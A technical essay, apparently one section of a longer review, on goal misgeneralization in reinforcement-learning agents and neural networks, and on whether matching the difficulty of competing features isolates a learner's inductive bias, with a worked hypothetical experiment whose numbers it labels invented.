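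If all values start at zero and an agent trains on one object φ, the model gives another object φ′ the value

(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

where τ is a constant that reflects how fully the agents learn their goals. The numbers on the diagonal of SSᵀ can be read as the strengths of the individual features. The others describe how training on one feature affects another. Leaving these out gives a rough estimate of how the value of a goal divides between its shape and its colour:

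| Training goal | Strength of colour | Strength of shape | Shape's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4.5 | 8.9 | 66% |
| Blue ring | 4.8 | 6.1 | 56% |
| Red diamond | 4.5 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Black diamond | 1.6 | 3.5 | 69% |

A saliency matrix is an alternative to matching. To match the delivery robot's paint and mark, an experimenter has to adjust them until they are equally difficult. With the matrix, the experimenter can leave them unequal, train robots on many combinations of paints and marks, and estimate the strength of each from the robots' choices. The estimates can then be used to predict what a robot will do after training on a new combination. Brown and Young fitted one matrix to all 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for a model that gave every outcome the same probability. Fitting separate scores to every agent and object would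 have reduced the error to 0.09.

However, the matrix does not show why a feature is strong. The strengths come from the same kind of choices that they predict, so they cannot separate a preference from a difference in difficulty. Separating them would require an independent measure of each feature's difficulty, such as how quickly an agent learns to find crosses when their colour varies. Features that were consistently stronger than their difficulty predicted would be evidence of a preference.

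Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. The averages for shape and colour combine several agents, but the result for the red diamond comes from a single agent. Given the experiments with yellow lines, another red-diamond agent might well behave differently.

### Why the findings need not conflict

The yellow-line experiments compared one pair of colours and one pair of shapes. Brown and Young's results show how much the choice of colours and shapes can matter, since a researcher who tested only their red diamond would have concluded that colour outweighs shape.

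The colours also overlap differently. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, so an agent trained on yellow can easily learn a method that fails on one of the other two, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each use a single channel. A red line disappears from the green channel on a black floor, but on a white floor red and blue objects both look dark in that channel. An agent that relied on the green channel would then see their shapes but no difference in colour. Brown and Young's walls were black, so their floor must have been lighter, and some of their agents may have learned to find objects this way.

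The original agents also had far fewer pixels from which to recognise a shape. This cannot fully explain their colour preference, which persisted in the smaller mazes, where the shapes were visible. The networks, the amount of training and the backgrounds also differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time. Both results can be correct for the particular objects and mazes tested, but neither shows that agents in general prefer colour or shape.

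### Difficulties peculiar to reinforcement learning

Two goals can be equally easy for a reinforcement-learning agent to recognise but not equally easy to learn, because where the agent goes partly determines which examples it sees. An image classifier, by contrast, learns from a fixed set of examples.

The agent that hoarded keys instead of opening chests may have done so partly because it came across keys more often. Making the reward denser can remove a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language models trained with reinforcement learning learned to choose a tool because of an irrelevant cue in the prompt. An additional reward for using the tool only when the task required it eliminated these shortcuts without lowering performance. But this reward also gave the model direct feedback on which uses were correct, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of density.

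An agent cannot learn that a goal is valuable until it reaches it. In the five-by-five mazes, an agent that moved at random reached an object after 96 steps on average, so even an untrained agent often earned a reward. This would happen much less often in a large maze. Shrinking the mazes therefore made the objects easier to find as well as to see. Some agents also learned search habits that did not depend on seeing anything. When both objects were invisible, these agents still reached one in 38 steps on average. A codelength measured on saved pictures can miss such differences in exploration, so a useful single-feature control is to count the steps of experience agents need to learn each goal alone in the same mazes.

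*Path length.* An agent may choose the nearer of two objects whatever its colour or shape. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the corner and cheese somewhere else, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The researchers predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the agent seemed to respond to cheese that looked close, even if the route was long.

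Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found 11 channels (here meaning grids of activations, not colours) that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often redirect the agent by changing a single activation. Since the network represented the cheese, a failure to see it is unlikely to explain why the agent went to the corner. The same agent pursued different goals in different mazes, so an overall percentage can hide variation between mazes.

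In Brown and Young's mazes, reaching the goal earned 1 point and every other step subtracted 0.1, so ten extra steps roughly cancelled the reward for reaching the goal. Training therefore strongly favoured short routes. Because the objects were placed at random, this didn't consistently help one of them, but an agent's preference for short routes can make a real preference for one object look weaker. A researcher could test for this by swapping the two objects in the same maze. An agent that follows shape should change its route, while one that goes to the nearest object should not.

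Obstacles can force an agent to touch one object on the way to another, as walls did in the original yellow-line mazes. They can also make one goal harder to reach in training. If enemies guarded every red door in the delivery robot's building, the robot might learn to avoid red doors even if it could recognise red perfectly.

*Order of training.* Brown and Young's agents often kept earlier preferences after training on a new goal. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first could also prevent the agent from learning about the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger. This is probably because seeking red already earned most of the reward in the second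 stage. The effect of order was fairly small overall, since a version of their model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

The order in which an agent learns goals can also matter within a single training run. If it learns an easy goal first, it will spend its time where that goal leads it, and may rarely see situations in which pursuing another goal would earn more reward.

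### How often training must separate the goals

The experiments with yellow lines and with pairs of objects trained agents on ambiguous data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead varied the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy would cost the agent reward. They used three tasks, all in mazes of 13 squares by 13:

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels needed with ordinary training |
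|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | go to the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained in the ordinary way earned much less reward on levels that separated the goals. They were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and successfully pursued the proxy goal on the others. In CoinRun, a share of 2% was enough to make a large difference, so there is no universal threshold.

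The kind of level that separates the two goals matters, as well as the share of such levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, their agent kept using location until the region was quite large. Cheese two squares from the corner separates the goals, but an agent that heads for the corner will still often come close to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that look for levels with high *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is close to zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is within reach somewhere else. The training program stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them more often, so a rare level that separates the goals can have a much larger influence.

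They prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. Practical methods only approximately minimize worst-case regret, but they usually did better than ordinary training. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible reward in each one, succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of such levels the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

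Without that knowledge, the program had to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had earned in the level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests because chests were scarce in the levels that separated the goals. The agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance, so the program underestimated the agent's regret. The version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. Exploration therefore affects both the agent and the method meant to correct it.

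More training helped somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% separating levels, agents given ordinary training still pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

Another experiment with the dish comes closest to matching the difficulty of two goals. The agent's input was a stack of grids, one of which showed the position of the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids showed the position of the dish. The extra copies added no information but made the dish easier to learn, roughly as if its signal were 2.4 times as strong. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, the two goals were symmetrical, and ordinary training was fairly robust even with a small share of separating levels. Adding more copies made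 goal misgeneralization considerably more likely.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that the extra grids create an inductive bias towards the dish. In the terms used for matched experiments, the grids created a difference in extractability, because only the input changed and the network and training algorithm stayed the same. The amount of evidence an agent needs against a proxy therefore depends partly on how easily it can detect each goal, as it did for the language models whose features had different codelengths.

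## Does equal difficulty isolate inductive bias?

Researchers who match the difficulty of two goals treat difficulty as a confounder. They reason that once difficulty is equal, any remaining preference must come from the learner. Other researchers count difficulty as part of the preference. In their view, if a network detects paint more easily than a mark, that ease is a property of the network, so matching the difficulty of the two removes some of the inductive bias that the experiment was meant to measure.

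### Difficulty as part of the bias

Lovering and colleagues found that relative codelength predicts how much evidence a model needs, and they conclude that extractability "can be viewed as an inductive bias". They argue that a pretrained model encodes a grammatical feature well enough when it can use that feature as easily as a surface feature of the text. On this view, equal difficulty is a goal for pretrained models, because a model that reaches it might need little or no extra evidence to generalise using the grammatical feature.

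Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, make this view precise. They treat a representation R and a probe design P as a single model, and calculate how probable the correct labels were before the probe had learned from any of them. Statisticians call this the Bayesian evidence:

evidence(R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

θ is the probe's weights, and p(θ | P) is the probability the design gives each setting of the weights before seeing the data. A design that is too simple gives the correct labels a low probability whatever its weights, while one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other labellings. Immer and colleagues define a representation's inductive bias for a task as the logarithm of the evidence under the best probe design. In their experiments on 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than trained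 ones, and the best representation depended on the task. For verb tense, fastText, which builds a fixed vector for each word from its parts, had a better inductive bias than the much larger BERT.

Evidence is closely related to codelength. The probability of a whole list of labels is a product of conditional probabilities, so

−log₂ p(y₁, …, y_n) = −log₂ p(y₁) − log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) − … − log₂ p(y_n | y₁, …, y_(n−1))

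The right-hand side is the online codelength for a learner that updates by Bayes's rule after every label. Under this definition, two features with equal codelengths have equal inductive bias, so an experiment that matches their codelengths leaves no difference in bias to measure.

Suppose an idealised delivery robot begins with a probability for each possible rule and discards any rule that a training example contradicts. It gives "follow the paint" a probability of 1/1,024 and "follow the mark" 1/8,192. Leaving aside rules that combine the two, learning the paint alone takes about 10 bits and learning the mark alone about 13. Ambiguous doors contradict neither rule, so "follow the paint" stays eight times as probable as "follow the mark". Each additional bit of difference between the codelengths doubles the odds in favour of the rule with the shorter one, and rules with equal codelengths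 are equally probable.

For this robot, the odds depend on the difference between the codelengths, not their ratio. Codelengths of 1,010 and 1,013 bits would also produce odds of eight to one, although their ratio is almost 1. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the difference predicted the required evidence about as well as the ratio did. Real networks learn by following gradients rather than discarding rules, and learning one feature can slow the learning of another. They could therefore still rely more on one of two features with equal codelengths.

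*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises a different objection, that measures like that of Immer and colleagues give the amount of inductive bias as a single number, which cannot help researchers choose between explanations of how the bias arises. The paint might be easy to learn because of the robot's architecture, pretraining or training algorithm, and the codelength could be the same in each case.

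### Difficulty as an artefact of the stimuli

Wolff and Wolff take nearly the opposite view. They reversed their networks' preferences by resizing the features, and they warn that reported biases "might be an artifact of some experimental setups". An experimenter can create or hide a preference by editing the test images, without changing the trained network. They also expect the preferences of people and machines to become more alike once experimenters control the strength and noise of each feature, but they have not tested this.

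The two views are compatible to some extent, because difficulty depends on both the stimulus and the learner. The experimenter chooses how many pixels a feature covers, but how much those pixels matter depends on the network. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the type of network determined which feature was learned. The task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. In training, every even digit had a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit had one in the bottom right. A fully connected network learned the patch's position and did badly when the patch moved at random. A Deep Sets network, which cuts the image into pieces and ignores their order, could not use the position and learned the digits instead.

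Both networks saw the same images, so the difference in how easily they learned the patch's position came from the networks, not the stimuli. Matching would also fail here, because no change to the patch's brightness or size would let the Deep Sets network learn its position. By contrast, the yellow lines in the maze images vanished when a program shrank the images. No learner could have detected them, so that difficulty came from the stimuli. Changing the learner while keeping the stimuli fixed can help separate the two sources.

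A matched experiment needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the choice it is meant to explain. Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as the factors that make a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. Taken literally, this means a model cannot prefer one of two equally available features, because anything that caused the preference would count as availability. Their experiments avoid this problem by setting amplification and nesting directly.

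### Three quantities

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers specify which of three quantities they want to know. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of the relative codelength. It is 0 when the goals are matched and −1 when the proxy needs half as many bits as the intended goal. Let p be the share of disagreement tests in which trained models follow the proxy, averaged over many training runs. A simple model of how they are related is

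log(p / (1 − p)) = b − kx

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose that b is 0.4 and k is 1.3 for the delivery robot.

The *total preference* is p on a task as it naturally occurs, including any difference in difficulty. If the paint needs a quarter as many bits as the mark, x is −2 and the robot follows the paint in about 95% of conflicts. Developers need the total preference to predict whether a system trained on particular data will pursue a proxy. The robot will enter the wrong rooms whether it prefers paint as such or merely finds it easier, so a test with matched doors would badly underestimate the risk.

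The *preference left at equal difficulty* is b. Here, the robot follows the paint in 60% of conflicts when the codelengths are equal. b is the quantity to measure when asking whether learners favour some kinds of goal as such, for example directions over objects in CoinRun. It also determines whether making the intended goal as easy as the proxy is enough. It isn't enough for this robot, because the two choices become equally likely only when the relative codelength reaches about 1.24, which means the mark has to be somewhat easier than the paint.

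The *sensitivity to difficulty*, k, measures how fast the preference changes as one goal becomes easier. Developers need it to predict how much they would gain by making the intended goal easier to detect. Hermann and colleagues measured something similar with images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried two equally predictive features. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its relative size increased, and if the circle was large enough, the network relied more on it even when it was less reliable. They also found that deeper networks have a larger shortcut bias. This might reflect a higher k, but depth could also change how difficult each feature is, and they did not measure codelengths.

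The formula is a convenience. The true relationship may be closer to a sudden switch, and k may depend on how predictive the features are. The average can also conceal a great deal, as another experiment by Murali and colleagues suggests. They stacked two images, using the top one as the proxy and the bottom one as the intended feature, with both perfectly predictive in training. They measured difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs before simple classifiers that read its activations settle on an answer. Then they blanked out the top image and tested a ResNet-18, with these results over four runs:

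| Proxy (depth) | Intended feature (depth) | Accuracy without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

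The networks learned the intended feature almost perfectly when the proxy was harder, but did no better than guessing when it was clearly easier. In the last pair, where the depths were closest, Murali and colleagues found that the choice varied with the random seed. An average near the middle can therefore come from runs with opposite preferences, and four runs are far too few to estimate b when that happens. This pair was also not matched, since the proxy still had half the depth of the digits.

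### Matching one measure leaves others unequal

A preference that remains when two features have equal codelength may disappear when researchers match the features on a different measure. One reason is that codelength adds up the loss throughout learning, so two features can have the same total but very different learning curves.

For example, Whitney and colleagues trained probes on handwritten digits, using either the raw pixels or a compressed version of each image from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. With 31,936 labels, the codelengths were 5,002 nats for the pixels and 4,898 for the compressed images, a ratio of 1.02. With 60 labels, they were 147 and 94 nats. The probe on compressed images learned much faster at first, but the probe on pixels had the lower loss at the end (0.10 against 0.13).

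These are two representations of the same labels, but two features of one network could have similar curves. A researcher would then count them as matched in difficulty, even though the network would learn one earlier and, on ambiguous data, might hardly learn the other. The resulting preference would seem unrelated to difficulty.

Two measures of difficulty can also rank features in the same order but disagree about how far apart they are. Murali and colleagues repeated their ranking using the average uncertainty of a group of linear models. The order was unchanged, but digits (0.491) and clothing (0.527) were now almost equal, whereas their prediction depths were 2.2 and 3.9. A researcher who used the linear models might have declared the two matched, and the ResNet-18 would then have seemed to prefer digits overwhelmingly at equal difficulty. This comparison is only approximate, because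 the linear models must have sorted images into more classes than the stacked images contained. Their uncertainty for photographs was 1.59, which is more than is possible with two classes.

The choice of data can also distort the measurement. Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation with the true label. If researchers measure difficulty on data where the proxy predicts the label, they partly measure predictivity, which is another reason to use separate data for each feature.

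### Learning the hard feature first

If networks favour easy features only because they learn them earlier, reversing the order should remove the advantage. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by measuring how strongly a network's activations represented each feature. Their network received 32 binary inputs and had a separate output for each of two features, so the features did not compete to predict the same label. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly.

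In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured a feature's strength by the share of the variation in the last hidden layer that its value could predict. That share was more than 50% for the easy feature and only about 5% for the hard one, so equal accuracy had not made the two features equally strong inside the network. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while it was learning the hard one.

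The researchers then trained new networks to master the hard feature before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated, so learning order explains only part of the difference.

Much of the rest appears to come from the number of ways a network can compute the hard feature. For example, to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These methods produce different patterns of activation, which the value of the final answer only partly predicts. Lampinen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation they could predict from every combination of the hard feature's inputs. On this broader measure, the gap vanished when they trained the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly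 stronger. The gap remained large when they trained both features simultaneously.

Lampinen and colleagues ask whether "bias" is the right word, since the two features require different computations and a network may naturally represent them differently. Their question is similar to the dispute about matching. Their result shows that matching accuracy and controlling learning order are not enough to equalise two features. It does not reveal a preference at equal difficulty, because the hard feature remained harder to compute even when the network learned it first.

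In image networks, the feature learned first was not always the one represented most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, again through separate outputs. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, whose extra connections let information skip layers, represented shape most strongly. In a later task with three objects and two-way labels, ResNets also represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The advantage of shape therefore depended on both the task and the architecture.

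The researchers also tested whether a strong representation of a feature leads to a preference for it. They trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned both the easy and the hard feature, using a label that both features matched equally often. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weakly predictive, but relied more on the easy one as predictivity rose. Differences in difficulty may therefore matter most when the training data is fully ambiguous, meaning that both features always match the label, and a value of k measured with less reliable features could be too low.

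### Larger and smaller models

Features that are matched for a small model may not be matched for a large one. Researchers who compare models of different sizes can either keep the stimuli fixed or adjust them until they are matched again for each model. These invented results for two delivery robots show how the methods can lead to opposite conclusions:

| Network | Doors | Paint, bits | Mark, bits | Relative codelength | Follows the paint |
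|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | original | 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 60% |
| Large | original | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Large | fainter mark | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 75% |

When the doors stay the same, the larger robot follows the paint less often than the small one. The owner of the building needs to know this before replacing the small robot. But the larger robot also finds the mark much easier, relative to the paint, than the small robot did. When the designers make the mark fainter, until the two are equally difficult for the larger robot, it follows the paint more often than the small robot did. Its preference for the paint at equal difficulty is therefore stronger, which the test with unchanged doors didn't show.

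Rematching requires a precise measurement for every model, which is hard to get even for small ones. When Cruz and colleagues measured codelengths for GPT-2 in their toxicity experiments, one pair had a relative codelength of 2.06 with a standard deviation of 0.42 over five runs. They did not measure codelengths separately for the larger version of GPT-2.

Recent comparisons of language models by size also keep the stimuli fixed, and their results vary. *WorldPM* (2025) studies models that predict which of two answers people will prefer. These models relied on style more than people did, but this reliance decreased as the models and their training data grew. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) had language models pick which of two entities had the larger value of a numerical property. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity came in the position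 the model favoured. Larger models relied more on their knowledge of the numbers, although the shortcuts still affected them.

Size made less difference in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same supervised fine-tuning data. All three learned accidental correlations in the data, such as leaving out the usual introductory sentence when a prompt contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model did so most consistently, but the results showed no clear pattern with size.

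Models of different sizes can settle on different behaviours after the same pretraining. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of mathematics data, then trained them with reinforcement learning. The smaller model ended up writing solutions as code in the style of one dataset, while the larger one ended up writing them in ordinary language. Before reinforcement learning, the larger model had used ordinary language least often and had been more accurate with the code format, so initial ease does not explain the outcome. The larger model may have improved faster in ordinary language, as the researchers' explanation suggests, or it may have shifted to that format for some other reason.

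None of these studies rematched the competing features for each model, so they describe how total preference changes with model size. A larger model may rely less on a shortcut because the intended feature is easier for it, because its preference for the shortcut at equal difficulty is weaker, or both.

### From matched pairs to ordinary tasks

Proxies in real tasks are often much easier than the intended goal, and the preference that remains at equal difficulty may then hardly affect the outcome. The first delivery robot followed the paint in 95% of conflicts when the paint needed a quarter as many bits as the mark. With no preference at equal difficulty (b = 0), it would still have followed the paint in 93%. The value of b matters more when the two goals are close in difficulty. Such cases might become more common as models improve, if they come to find both goals easy, though one goal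 can still be much easier for them than the other.

Murali and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. It classified 97.2% of the training images correctly, but only 59.9% of test images with the backgrounds reversed. Its prediction depths suggested that it relied on simple features from the first layer, and heat maps showed that these were mostly in the background. Training a network on balanced photographs raised test accuracy to 80.2%. About half the errors remained even without the misleading correlation, which suggests that the animals themselves were hard to recognise. The experiment cannot show whether the network would prefer backgrounds to animals at equal difficulty, but a developer can see that balanced photographs help without knowing this.

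Pairs that researchers can match closely, such as "contains 1" and "contains 2", also tend to be unusual. To make the colour of a door as hard to learn as the rule that three digits must add up to an even number, the robot's designers might have to fade the paint until it is barely visible. The robot's choice between faint paint and clear digits may be a poor guide to its choice between bright paint and clear digits, even after correcting for difficulty.

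Ramanauskas and Şimşek are similarly cautious about their simplified mazes, and expect more complex agents to prefer colour or shape even if theirs did not. A series of pairs from matched to very unequal would be a better basis for predictions than matched pairs alone. Researchers could estimate b and k from part of the series, predict the model's choices on an ordinary task they had left out, and measure how far off the prediction was.

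## A matched experiment worked step by step

Cruz and colleagues measured codelengths over several seeds and tested their models after fully ambiguous training, but few of their feature pairs were close to equal in difficulty. The hypothetical experiment below adds the missing steps, and all its numbers are invented.

A company fine-tunes a small pretrained language model to sort customer messages into refund requests and everything else. The intended feature is whether the message asks for a refund, in whatever words. Each message also names one product, and the proxy is whether that product is on list A or list B. In the training data, every refund request happens to name a product on list A, and every other message names a product on list B.

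The designers control the proxy's difficulty through the number of products. With one product on each list, the model has to learn two names, and with 250 on each, it has to learn 500. It has to learn each name separately because nothing about a name indicates its list. Marty and colleagues made one of their image features harder in a similar way, by drawing a watermark from a larger set of random patterns. The designers make up the product names, so pretraining should not link them to refunds, and they draw new lists for every run. Any product can appear in any message, so they can build all four combinations of the two features.

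### Measuring each feature alone

The designers write 8,192 messages in which the four combinations of the two features are equally common, so neither feature helps predict the other. They use the same messages for both features and change only the labels, which are refund request or not for the intended feature and list A or list B for the proxy. This design avoids a problem in the experiments of Lovering and colleagues, where a feature's codelength depended on which kinds of example they used. Marty and colleagues also shuffled every feature except the one they were measuring. They used the resulting codelengths to predict how much data would make a network switch features, and their predictions correlated at 0.976 with the observed switching points.

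The designers first run single-feature controls, training the model on each set of labels and requiring 99% accuracy on new messages with new wording. The model meets this requirement for the intended feature and for lists of up to 500 products. It reaches only 90% with a list of 2,000 products, so the designers drop that proxy.

They then measure codelengths with the online code. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data, which here would be eight messages. Models trained on so few messages tend to overfit, so the designers end the first block at 64 messages and double the total with each later block. Each codelength requires seven training runs, but together they use 8,128 messages, about as many as one ordinary run. Over five seeds, the intended feature averages 600 bits. Twelve proxies with lists of different lengths range from about 130 to 3,000 bits, and guessing would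 take 8,192 bits.

### Measuring the chosen pairs again

The designers pick five proxies with relative codelengths near 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Pairs on both sides of 1 show how the model's choice between the two features changes as either one becomes the easier one.

Choosing a pair because it measured close to 1 tends to select pairs that measured that way partly by chance. Suppose the designers try many lists of about 80 products, whose true ratios average 0.8 and vary by about 7% from list to list. If a single measurement is typically off by 15%, a list that measures exactly 1 will probably have a true ratio of about 0.84. If the measurement is instead an average over five seeds, a list that measures 1 will probably have a true ratio of about 0.91, which is still not a match. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar effect in ordinary training, where the best of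 many runs scored substantially higher than the expected score of a single run.

The remedy is to measure the five chosen pairs again with 20 fresh seeds and use only the new values. Suppose these are 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Real values would be less tidy, but the analysis doesn't need round numbers.

An error of 15% per run is realistic. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the relative codelength ranged from about 5% to 21% of its value, depending on the pair.

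### A pair that should come out even

Before testing the product lists, the designers run a pair of goals that the model has no reason to choose between, "contains token A" and "contains token B". The tokens are two nonsense words placed at random positions in the message. Half of the training messages contain both words and half contain neither. Each run uses new words, and a coin toss decides which one counts as intended.

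The relative codelength should be 1. Cruz and colleagues measured 1.01 for a pair of this kind, with a standard deviation of 0.06. An individual model may follow one word in every test message, but over many runs the split should be even. In about 19 out of 20 experiments with 200 runs each, the intended word should win between 86 and 114 times. Here it wins 104 times, which is within that range.

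If the intended feature had won 130 times, the coin toss would rule out a peculiarity of the words as the cause, so something in the procedure would have to favour the intended feature, such as a program that always inserts the intended word first. But this calibration cannot show whether codelength is a fair way to compare a list of names with the meaning of a sentence, because the two words are features of the same kind.

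### Fitting the curve

The designers now train the model on 8,192 fully ambiguous messages, half with both features and half with neither. The disagreement test has 500 refund requests about products on list B and 500 other messages about products on list A. Suppose 60 runs per pair finish training successfully, and each follows one feature throughout the test:

| Products | Proxy, bits | Intended feature, bits | Relative codelength | Runs that follow the intended feature | Share |
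|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 600 | 0.25 | 5 of 60 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 300 | 600 | 0.5 | 12 of 60 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 600 | 600 | 1 | 24 of 60 | 0.40 |
| 220 | 1,200 | 600 | 2 | 39 of 60 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 2,400 | 600 | 4 | 50 of 60 | 0.83 |

They fit the curve

logit P(intended) = a + b · log₂(relative codelength)

where logit P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). The result is a = −0.4 and b = 1. This is the delivery robot's formula rewritten for the intended feature instead of the proxy, so a now represents the preference left at equal difficulty, and b the sensitivity to difficulty.

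When the two features are equally difficult by this measure, the relative codelength is 1 and its logarithm is zero. At that point on the curve, the model follows the meaning of the message in 40% of conflicts and the product list in 60%. It follows each equally often when the relative codelength is 2^0.4, or about 1.32. The product list would then take about 790 bits and the refund request 600. Each doubling of the relative codelength multiplies the odds of following the intended feature by about 2.7.

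Both results are uncertain because runs differ by chance. The 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.47 for the share at equal difficulty and about 1.09 to 1.60 for the ratio at which the choice is even. Neither interval accounts for errors in the codelengths.

### How errors in codelength change the result

An error that changes every ratio by the same proportion shifts the whole curve sideways. If all the measured ratios are 20% too high, the share at equal difficulty appears to be 0.34 instead of 0.40, and the even point moves from 1.32 to 1.58. If they are 20% too low, the share appears to be 0.48 and the even point 1.06, so the preference almost disappears. Lovering and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1.26 for a pair that should have been symmetric, so errors of this size occur. The intended feature's codelength needs to be measured with particular care because it enters all five ratios.

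Errors that add the same number of bits to both features matter less, because they change the slope of the curve more than they change the preference at equal difficulty. For example, the first 64 labels take 64 bits to encode for every feature. Without those bits, the ratio of 0.25 would be 0.16, but a ratio of 1 would still be 1.

Random errors, which differ from pair to pair, flatten the curve. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in medical research, gives the factor by which they shrink the slope of a straight line:

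variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

The factor is only approximate for a logistic curve, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains. On the log₂ scale, the true ratios have a variance of 2 and a single measurement has an error variance of about 0.04, so the slope would shrink by only 2%. If the designers had kept all five ratios between 0.71 and 1.41, the variance of the true ratios would be 0.125 and the slope would shrink by 24%. Averaging measurements from five seeds would reduce that loss to about 6%, according to the formula for repeated measurements in *Carpet-dust chemicals as measures of exposure*.

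When the curve flattens, it rotates around the middle of the measured pairs. With ratios centred on 1, a slope that is 24% too low moves the even point to 1.44 but barely changes the share at equal difficulty. If the ratios ran from 0.35 to 0.71, the same error in slope would put that share at 0.34 and the even point at 1.80. This is another reason to choose pairs on both sides of 1.

### How close counts as matched

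The tolerable mismatch depends on the slope, b. Near equal difficulty, a small error in the log₂ ratio changes the share by about b × P × (1 − P) times that error, and this factor is 0.24 here. To keep the change below five percentage points, the ratio must be between about 0.87 and 1.16; for two points, it must be between 0.94 and 1.06. If b were 3, even the five-point limit would require a ratio between 0.95 and 1.05.

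The tolerance also has to be small compared with the preference that the designers want to detect. If the true ratio were 0.76, a model with a slope of 1 and no preference would follow the intended feature 40% of the time. An experimenter who accepted any ratio within 25% of 1 could mistake the effect of this mismatch for a preference.

If each measurement has an error of 15%, the average of five seeds is accurate to within about 13%, and the average of 20 to within about 6%. Five seeds are therefore barely enough for the five-point limit, and the two-point limit needs about 20 seeds.

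### How many training runs

The independent observations are the training runs, not the 1,000 test messages, because one model answers all of the messages. The number of runs needed depends on how much their results differ.

Models fine-tuned on the same data can generalize very differently even when their ordinary test accuracy is similar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But it ranged from 0% to 66.2% on examples that swapped the subject and object, which a model gets wrong if it relies on shared words.

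If every run follows one feature throughout, each result is like a coin toss. To distinguish a share of 0.40 from 0.50 with an 80% chance of success, using the usual 5% significance level, the designers need about

(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))² / 0.1² ≈ 194 runs

at a ratio of 1. With runs spread over all five pairs, they need about 300, but also learn the slope. Five runs would be nearly useless, since two or three of them would follow the intended feature under either hypothesis.

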